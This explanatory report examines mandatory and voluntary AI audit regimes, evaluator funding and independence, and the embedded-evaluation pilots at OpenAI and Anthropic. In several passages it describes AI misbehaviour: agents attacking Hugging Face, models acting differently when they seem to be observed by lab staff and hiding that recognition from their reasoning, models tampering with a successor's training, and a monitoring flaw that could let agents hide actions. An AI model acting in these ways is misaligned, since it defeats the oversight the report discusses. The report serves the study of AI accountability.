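Every business described so far needs customers who want its product, but a legal duty to hire an auditor can create customers who would rather not buy. To do that reliably, a rule has to specify who must be assessed, who may assess them, against what criteria, how often, and the penalty for refusing. A developer can put off the audit if there is no penalty, and can satisfy a rule that lacks criteria with the cheapest report available.

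The table compares the main rules and pledges as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must be assessed | By whom | Against what | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
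| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors that the state designates or registers | Depends on the audit | No schedule | None for skipping an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Under study | Under study | Under study | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Severe risks named in the code | As part of a model's risk assessment | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
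| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | No standard | No schedule | None |

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Those two states' laws rely mostly on developers to assess themselves and publish the results (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to add a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

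The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (counting affiliated companies), have to hire an auditor. A covered company with $300 million in revenue would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't need an audit. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

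The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, which would presumably stop Promptfoo from auditing OpenAI, its new owner. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or similar crime unsupervised, or evading control. Each large developer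 has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its models and decides whether to release them, but it sets its own thresholds.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that helps 10% of test subjects complete a dangerous laboratory task, and a second developer sets the limit at 50%. Both then release models that help 30%. The auditor has to report a deviation at the first company but not at the second, although the releases are equally dangerous. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. The Act partly counters this by requiring them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

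The auditor doesn't have to test the model. The Act creates some indirect demand for evaluators, because a developer's framework must cover its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarise how far third parties were involved. But the Act sets no minimum for outside testing, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting very little of it.

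The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details whose publication would threaten security, but it must describe what it removed and why.

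Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum fine is small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins. If an audit costs $4 million a year, a developer that skipped three would save $12 million and face fines of at most $7 million, assuming a court counted one violation a year. Refusing would probably cost more than those fines, since failing to publish the report might count as another violation and customers could ask why there was no audit. The Act gives no one the power to block a model because of a bad report, but a developer that breaks its own framework also violates the Act, so a critical audit could give the attorney general evidence for a fine.

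Auditors will be able to identify many of their potential customers well before the first audits. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state's emergency management agency will publish a list of the developers that file.

The agency may accept compliance with a federal regime in place of the Illinois audit if that regime also requires independent audits and is at least substantially equivalent on catastrophic risk and incident reporting. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act creates no demand for audits unless Congress passes it, and it would have to meet the same test to replace the Illinois audit. Auditors would keep their customers if a federal audit requirement replaced the state one, but would lose them if Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits.

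### California regulates the sellers

California has passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires an AI developer to hire one. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will have to show expertise, describe their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing organizations that misrepresent their work or lose their independence. The scheme is voluntary, according to a California State Senate press release.

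AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. That presumably means California law, so an audit under the Illinois law might not count as one, even if the developer and auditor were both in California. Auditors will be working under the Illinois law for a year before California's registry has to open.

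Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have created more demand for audits. Under the original version, if someone sued the developer of a certified model over injury or damage, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption as they rewrote the bill (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

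A hypothetical lawsuit shows how much the change could matter to sellers. A developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 20% chance of losing. A certificate that cut that chance to 10% would be worth $10 million to the developer, compared with $2 million if the same audit served only as useful evidence and cut the chance to 18%. The stronger protection has a drawback for the public, since a victim might lose a good case because a private certifier had missed something.

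A later draft would have created a state commission to publish two sets of audit standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law leaves the agency to consult working groups and draw on existing standards when it sets criteria for auditors. Buyers will therefore know that a designated auditor met the state's criteria, but two designated auditors could still use very different methods.

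The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an agency estimate that running a registry of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, testified for the bill and said it could strengthen trust in the field. The company also stood to gain if registration kept out less careful competitors.

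Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study licensing for AI auditors and recommend a bill. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition predicts that legislators will consider one in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them, so its forecast may be optimistic.

### Outside evaluation in Europe

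The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign as one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A shortage of evaluators can therefore reduce the demand that the Code creates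 for their work.

The European code creates demand for evaluations of what a model can do, while Illinois requires audits of whether a company has kept to its own rules. Irregular or Gray Swan could sell these evaluations with little change to their business. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, with help from contractors such as FAR.AI's consortium.

EU fines can be much larger. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a developer with turnover of €10 billion, about a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. But the fine is for breaking the Act, and a developer that hasn't signed the code may try to show compliance another way.

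### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, under which each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems are fixed.

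The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". As the National Law Review points out, it leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means, which methods to use and whether anyone will publish the results. The accord suggests that the government might turn the steps into law later. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

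The accord has no penalties, but it may produce sales sooner than any of the state laws. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire an auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

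Some of these sales would have happened anyway. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. It also reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. That distrust may help accounting and security firms, which have fewer such ties, win contracts over specialists who know more about AI models.

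Audit firms have criticised the accord for its lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a company that had helped design the safeguards it was judging, or leave the biggest risks out of the contract. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Where appropriate, she would also require accreditation, in which an outside body checks that an assessor is competent and impartial. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business.

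*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes the more openly commercial argument that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut, as well as protecting the public. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one costs $300,000. Both satisfy the accord, and if nobody outside the company reads the report, the developer saves $2.7 million by choosing the superficial audit.

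Both firms would benefit from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, but their complaint is accurate, and the National Law Review found the same gaps. Their interest matters more when choosing a remedy. A requirement for audit credentials, for example, could favour firms like them over evaluators who are better at finding dangerous behaviour in models.

### How much revenue the rules could produce

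No fees for mandatory audits of frontier developers are on record yet. The best available evidence of their cost is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That figure excludes staff and covers a single incident, so it indicates only what computing might cost in a technical audit.

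Three invented audits give a range of possible fees. Each assumes that one specialist costs $500,000 a year, including overheads.

- A review of documents takes four people three months and costs $500,000.
- A technical audit takes ten people six months and uses $500,000 of computing, for a total of $3 million.
- A continuous audit employs 25 people all year and uses $2.5 million of computing, for a total of $15 million.

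The number of customers is also uncertain. Six companies signed the accord, but Illinois's audit requirement would cover Nvidia only if it had trained a sufficiently large model. It may also cover other technology companies that didn't sign. The table therefore uses counts of four, eight and 15 developers.

| Developers | Document review | Technical audit | Continuous audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 million | $12 million | $60 million |
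| 8 | $4 million | $24 million | $120 million |
| 15 | $7.5 million | $45 million | $225 million |

The middle estimate of $24 million a year is about a quarter of LMArena's annualised revenue. The largest is only about 4% of New Market Pitch's $5.5 billion estimate for the AI safety market. The estimates depend more on the audit fee than on the number of customers, because the fee varies by a factor of 30 and the number of developers by a factor of less than four. The Illinois law's value to sellers will therefore depend largely on how thorough an audit has to be.

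If each missed audit counted as one violation, a company that cared only about fines would pay no more than $3 million a year for an audit. It would need another reason to buy the continuous audit, such as a customer's demands or pressure from the federal government.

Adding the accord's six signatories to the Illinois total could count some audits twice, because one audit could satisfy both requirements. European evaluations would add revenue because they require tests of the models themselves. A developer might give its auditor the results of those tests, which would make the audit cheaper.

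### Who could do the work

Under the middle estimate, the audits would take 40 person-years of work, less than Irregular's 50 employees could do in a year. But if eight developers all wanted six-month audits at the same time, auditors would need 80 people. Auditing eight developers continuously would take 200 people.

Qualified auditors are hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the missing role's work. Krywko reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, along with other doubts about whether the profession is ready. Developers want the same experts for their own teams, so an audit firm that pays much less will struggle to keep them.

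Existing companies each have some of the skills a formal audit requires. Evaluators such as Irregular know how to attack a model, but an audit also involves tracing who approved a decision, checking that records are complete and defending a signed conclusion. Security auditors such as Schellman and A-LIGN already do that kind of work. Desai acknowledges that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The Illinois law allows a company to contract with outside specialists, so an audit firm could lead the work and hire an evaluator for the technical parts.

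Past investments could rule out some auditors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire probably couldn't audit Anthropic in Illinois while Anthropic held those shares. The Act is less clear about an evaluator that earns most of its income from the developer it would audit, because it permits fees and doesn't define a financial interest.

Large accounting firms could recruit more people and already manage conflicts of interest across thousands of clients. But their annual revenue is tens of billions of dollars, so even the largest figure in the table would hardly affect their results. Approving a developer's controls shortly before a disaster could also damage their reputation with every other client. The Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light. An accounting firm might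 accept the risk to gain experience that it could sell to deployers, a much larger group of customers. It might also limit its opinion to documents and internal procedures, where its usual methods work best.

### What an auditor can certify

Auditors can probably answer many of the questions in the Illinois law with existing methods. They can check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised and obtained the right approvals before releasing a model. These checks use emails, computer logs and interviews, as audits of security procedures do. Chiodo says access to people matters most, because an auditor may learn no more from a million documents than from none.

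The auditor still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Accountants distinguish between reasonable assurance, which requires extensive checks, and limited assurance, which usually means only that they found no sign of a serious problem. The Illinois law doesn't say which level it requires. It refers to best practices and to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for audits of financial statements. Neither specifies how many attacks an auditor should try on a model or how many failures are acceptable. The best-known American framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary and under revision.

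Auditors would need much better methods to give a formal opinion that a model is safe. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. With employees of AI laboratories, they gave somewhat more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. The effects were small on average, but an average can hide rare failures that an auditor might need to know about. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor is less likely to notice the change in behaviour.

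Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could use both methods and still miss a failure that appears only in unusual conditions. For now, an auditor can more credibly certify that a developer ran its promised tests than that those tests would have caught a dangerous model.

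## Who pays the evaluator, and what that does to independence

Under the client-pays model, a developer usually chooses its evaluator, pays it, controls what it can see and decides whether to hire it again. Even an evaluator with excellent methods may hesitate to report a serious danger if it could lose the next contract by doing so. The Illinois audit law doesn't remove this pressure, because a developer can presumably replace its auditor the following year.

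### How a harsh report costs the evaluator money

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer, which has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year after a mild report. A harsh report lowers that chance to 50% for the next renewal only. A developer that renews stays for another ten years on average, so the evaluator can expect nine more years of work after a mild report (90% of ten) and five after a harsh one (50% of ten). Even if nobody threatens or bribes the evaluator, the harsh report costs it four years of expected profit, or $2 million.

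The evaluator also has reasons to be honest. It has a reputation to protect, and some clients want to know about problems. The online shop with the refund agent would want to hear about a hole in its guardrail so it could fix it before losing money. A developer also benefits from learning about a problem privately, but it may lose customers or attract regulators' attention if the evaluator publishes it. The pressure is therefore likely to affect what evaluators publish more than what they tell the developer.

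Evaluations can become more lenient overall even if every evaluator reports honestly by its own standards. In a hypothetical market, strict and lenient evaluators each start with half of the contracts. Every year, developers end half of the strict evaluators' contracts and a tenth of the lenient evaluators' contracts, then divide that work equally between the two groups. The strict evaluators' share would gradually fall to about one contract in six.

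Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that the evaluator's worry is "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who leads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could start approving whatever they see. Fathom has a stake in the argument because it promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators, but research on other industries supports his concern.

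### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

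The new system randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at some plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one, so incentives explain much of the false reporting, and a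 few dishonest audit firms can't account for it.

AI evaluators may respond to incentives in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly. Many of their staff took the job because they worry about catastrophic risk, which probably makes them less willing to hide a danger. But the same worry gives them a reason to protect their access to the most advanced models, which a harsh report could put at risk.

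An AI evaluator's accuracy is also harder to check than a smoke inspector's. A smoke reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second inspector can measure the same chimney a few days later. No law limits how often a model may deceive its users, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether an answer was deceptive.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many auditors could do the job. Few organisations can investigate a frontier model, and they specialise in different risks, so a biosecurity laboratory can't simply swap clients with a company that tests hacking ability. The experiment also tested its changes as a package, so its results don't show how much a central fund would have helped if plants had still chosen their own auditors. It is therefore limited evidence about individual remedies for AI.

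Credit ratings are a less controlled comparison. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies that judged how likely a borrower was to repay, but since then borrowers have paid for most ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities each working day in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded. Faulty models and a widespread failure to foresee the fall in house prices also contributed to the downgrades, so the 83% doesn't measure the effect of who paid. But a few large banks supplied much of the agencies' mortgage business, and AI evaluators depend on even fewer developers.

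### Taking no fee, or insisting on one

METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had already given METR computing credits and some non-public access before then, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

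Free computing creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with it. The conflict still matters, because an evaluator that has planned an investigation around $400,000 of free computing would have to shrink the work or find the money elsewhere if the developer withdrew the offer.

METR's funding from donors has grown substantially. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but even spread over three years, the $71 million would come to about $24 million a year.

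Donations can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who owns shares in a developer, or whose friends work there, could influence an evaluator without signing a contract with it. METR's rule excludes the companies and their executives, but AFP's account in The Straits Times doesn't mention a similar rule for investors.

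Refusing a fee also doesn't give the evaluator more control over the work. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

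Apollo Research, a former nonprofit, takes the opposite view on fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should follow the example of larger, established industries and be paid fair market value for their work. A field that relied on donors could employ only as many evaluators as donors chose to fund, while paying customers can support more as demand for tests grows.

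To limit its conflict of interest, Apollo refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome. It takes no unrelated grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in an organisation can't take part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research.

These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good result or buying influence through a grant. They don't remove the $2 million loss in the invented example, because the developer paid the full fee and then chose another evaluator. A limit on the share of revenue that can come from any one client would help. The accountants' international code of ethics requires extra safeguards if an audit firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one major client for two years running. An evaluator would need at least seven clients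 of equal size to stay under 15%, which is hard with so few frontier developers. Apollo could become less dependent on developers by selling its monitoring software to deployers, but a developer that bought the software would gain another way to put pressure on Apollo.

Transluce publishes its independence and transparency policy. It accepted computing, equipment and office space, but no payment, for its work at OpenAI in late 2026.

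### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Evaluators had asked for this because they usually saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might, for example, tamper with its successor's training while only the developer's staff were using it. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, which a test of the model alone can't check.

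On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table combines the evaluators' own descriptions with extracts from OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo, 2026) sets out Apollo's plans, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms.

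| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Subject | Who pays | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | No figure, but Apollo normally charges | Two reports, with redactions | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
| METR | No figure | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR takes no money from AI companies | A public report, with redactions | Mowshowitz |
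| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing | A report on released models only, with redactions | Transluce |
| Goodfire | No figure | Problems visible inside a model during training | No figure | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's staff | Mowshowitz |

Goodfire's project is the least like an independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. OpenAI had also recently explored buying the company. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but readers should treat its published findings more like a supplier's report than an auditor's.

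Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

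Under the publication terms, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model lied about its work, it could tell OpenAI's management and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The public would not learn about the lie from the report, even though the dangers of unreleased models are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a developer. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions about released models.

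METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the access the two sides agree on. As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the arrangement covers less than METR proposed in October. METR had said that investigators should ideally see the code and internal systems that an employee studying the same question could use.

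### The limits on Apollo's work

Apollo is examining four claims: that training does not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out this subversion, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold anything just because it would look bad.

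Apollo's researchers can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts them, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to go elsewhere.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. If it couldn't see those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined a request for confirmation and how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might not know that it concerned a monitor.

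Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency", and it can also publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. It described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader access, but its position appears to have hardened in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, reportedly said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives few details, but its account fits the narrow terms that Apollo had already published.

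If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to examine its first claim for part of one model but say little about the other three. Nightingale, an AI safety research group, warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive result. In that case, the project could not provide the reassurance OpenAI had hoped for, though this would not be evidence that OpenAI's models are dangerous.

Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, had already criticised all four agreements in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's control over the evaluators' staff and sources. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support most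 of its complaints.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Some of its restrictions clearly serve to stop evaluators from carrying trade secrets to a rival. Any company with valuable secrets could reasonably run security checks on outside staff. Limiting evaluators to a list of approved employees is harder to justify on those grounds, since a confidentiality agreement could cover what they learn from any employee.

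The new terms improve on those of an earlier exercise. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Under the new terms, Apollo and Transluce can discuss how redactions affect their conclusions.

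### The dismissed employees

In October, a month before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. It said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

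OpenAI disputes their account. It said at the time that it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information. The public evidence doesn't show which messages led to the dismissals or whether OpenAI would have responded the same way to a similar breach in another department.

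Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If many employees share that fear, they will tell evaluators less, regardless of who is right in the dispute or what the contracts allow. Balesni has an interest in how people see the dispute, so his report is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Apollo and METR could find out more by asking to interview employees privately, as METR did in its October proposals to developers.

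Korbak later described Altman's promise as an "overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had no legal obligation to run them, but agreed that they did not meet the promise. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Altman's promise, as reported, had no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep it with a later project.

### What Anthropic has done

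Anthropic has moved closer to keeping the pledge that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

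Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact passages in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's six evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. To protect Anthropic's secrets, the evaluators can't share their work even with METR colleagues who cooperate with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can check the evaluators' reasoning before METR publishes it.

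Those terms may partly reflect public pressure. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The main test of the terms will come when METR finds something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR is known to have reached the third level.

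Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than eight times METR's yearly income if donors spread their $71 million over three years. Some of Anthropic's investment may pay for its own staff and equipment.

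Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, a clear example of the client-pays model. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it might stand up to Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it may not want to offend a company whose models its customers use. In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter proposing that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would need to show that it meets this condition.

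Anthropic says that direct payment should eventually be replaced by funding from governments or a common pool. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A major difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or remove them after a bad report, whereas Anthropic chose METR voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

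### What each remedy would fix

Each remedy below takes away one of the developer's means of influencing an evaluator.

| Remedy | What the developer loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fees | Direct control over the fee | Choice of evaluator, unless the pool chooses |
| Assignment by a regulator | Choice of evaluator and the power not to renew | Control over access, unless the law guarantees it |
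| Fixed terms | The power to end the work early | The power not to renew |
| Philanthropic funding | Control over the fee | Choice of evaluator and control over access |
| Publication rights | The power to hide a bad result | Every financial means of pressure |

Pooling fees does little for an evaluator's independence if developers still choose who evaluates them. Suppose eight developers each paid $5 million into a fund, enough for 13 of the $3 million technical audits imagined earlier. If each developer could choose which evaluator received the money, a harsh report would cost the evaluator the same $2 million in future profit as before. The fund's managers would have to choose the evaluators instead. They would also have to be independent of the developers, who might all prefer an evaluator that didn't question practices they shared. American supervision of national banks avoids both problems.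 The banks pay fees to a federal regulator, which employs the examiners and decides where to send them.

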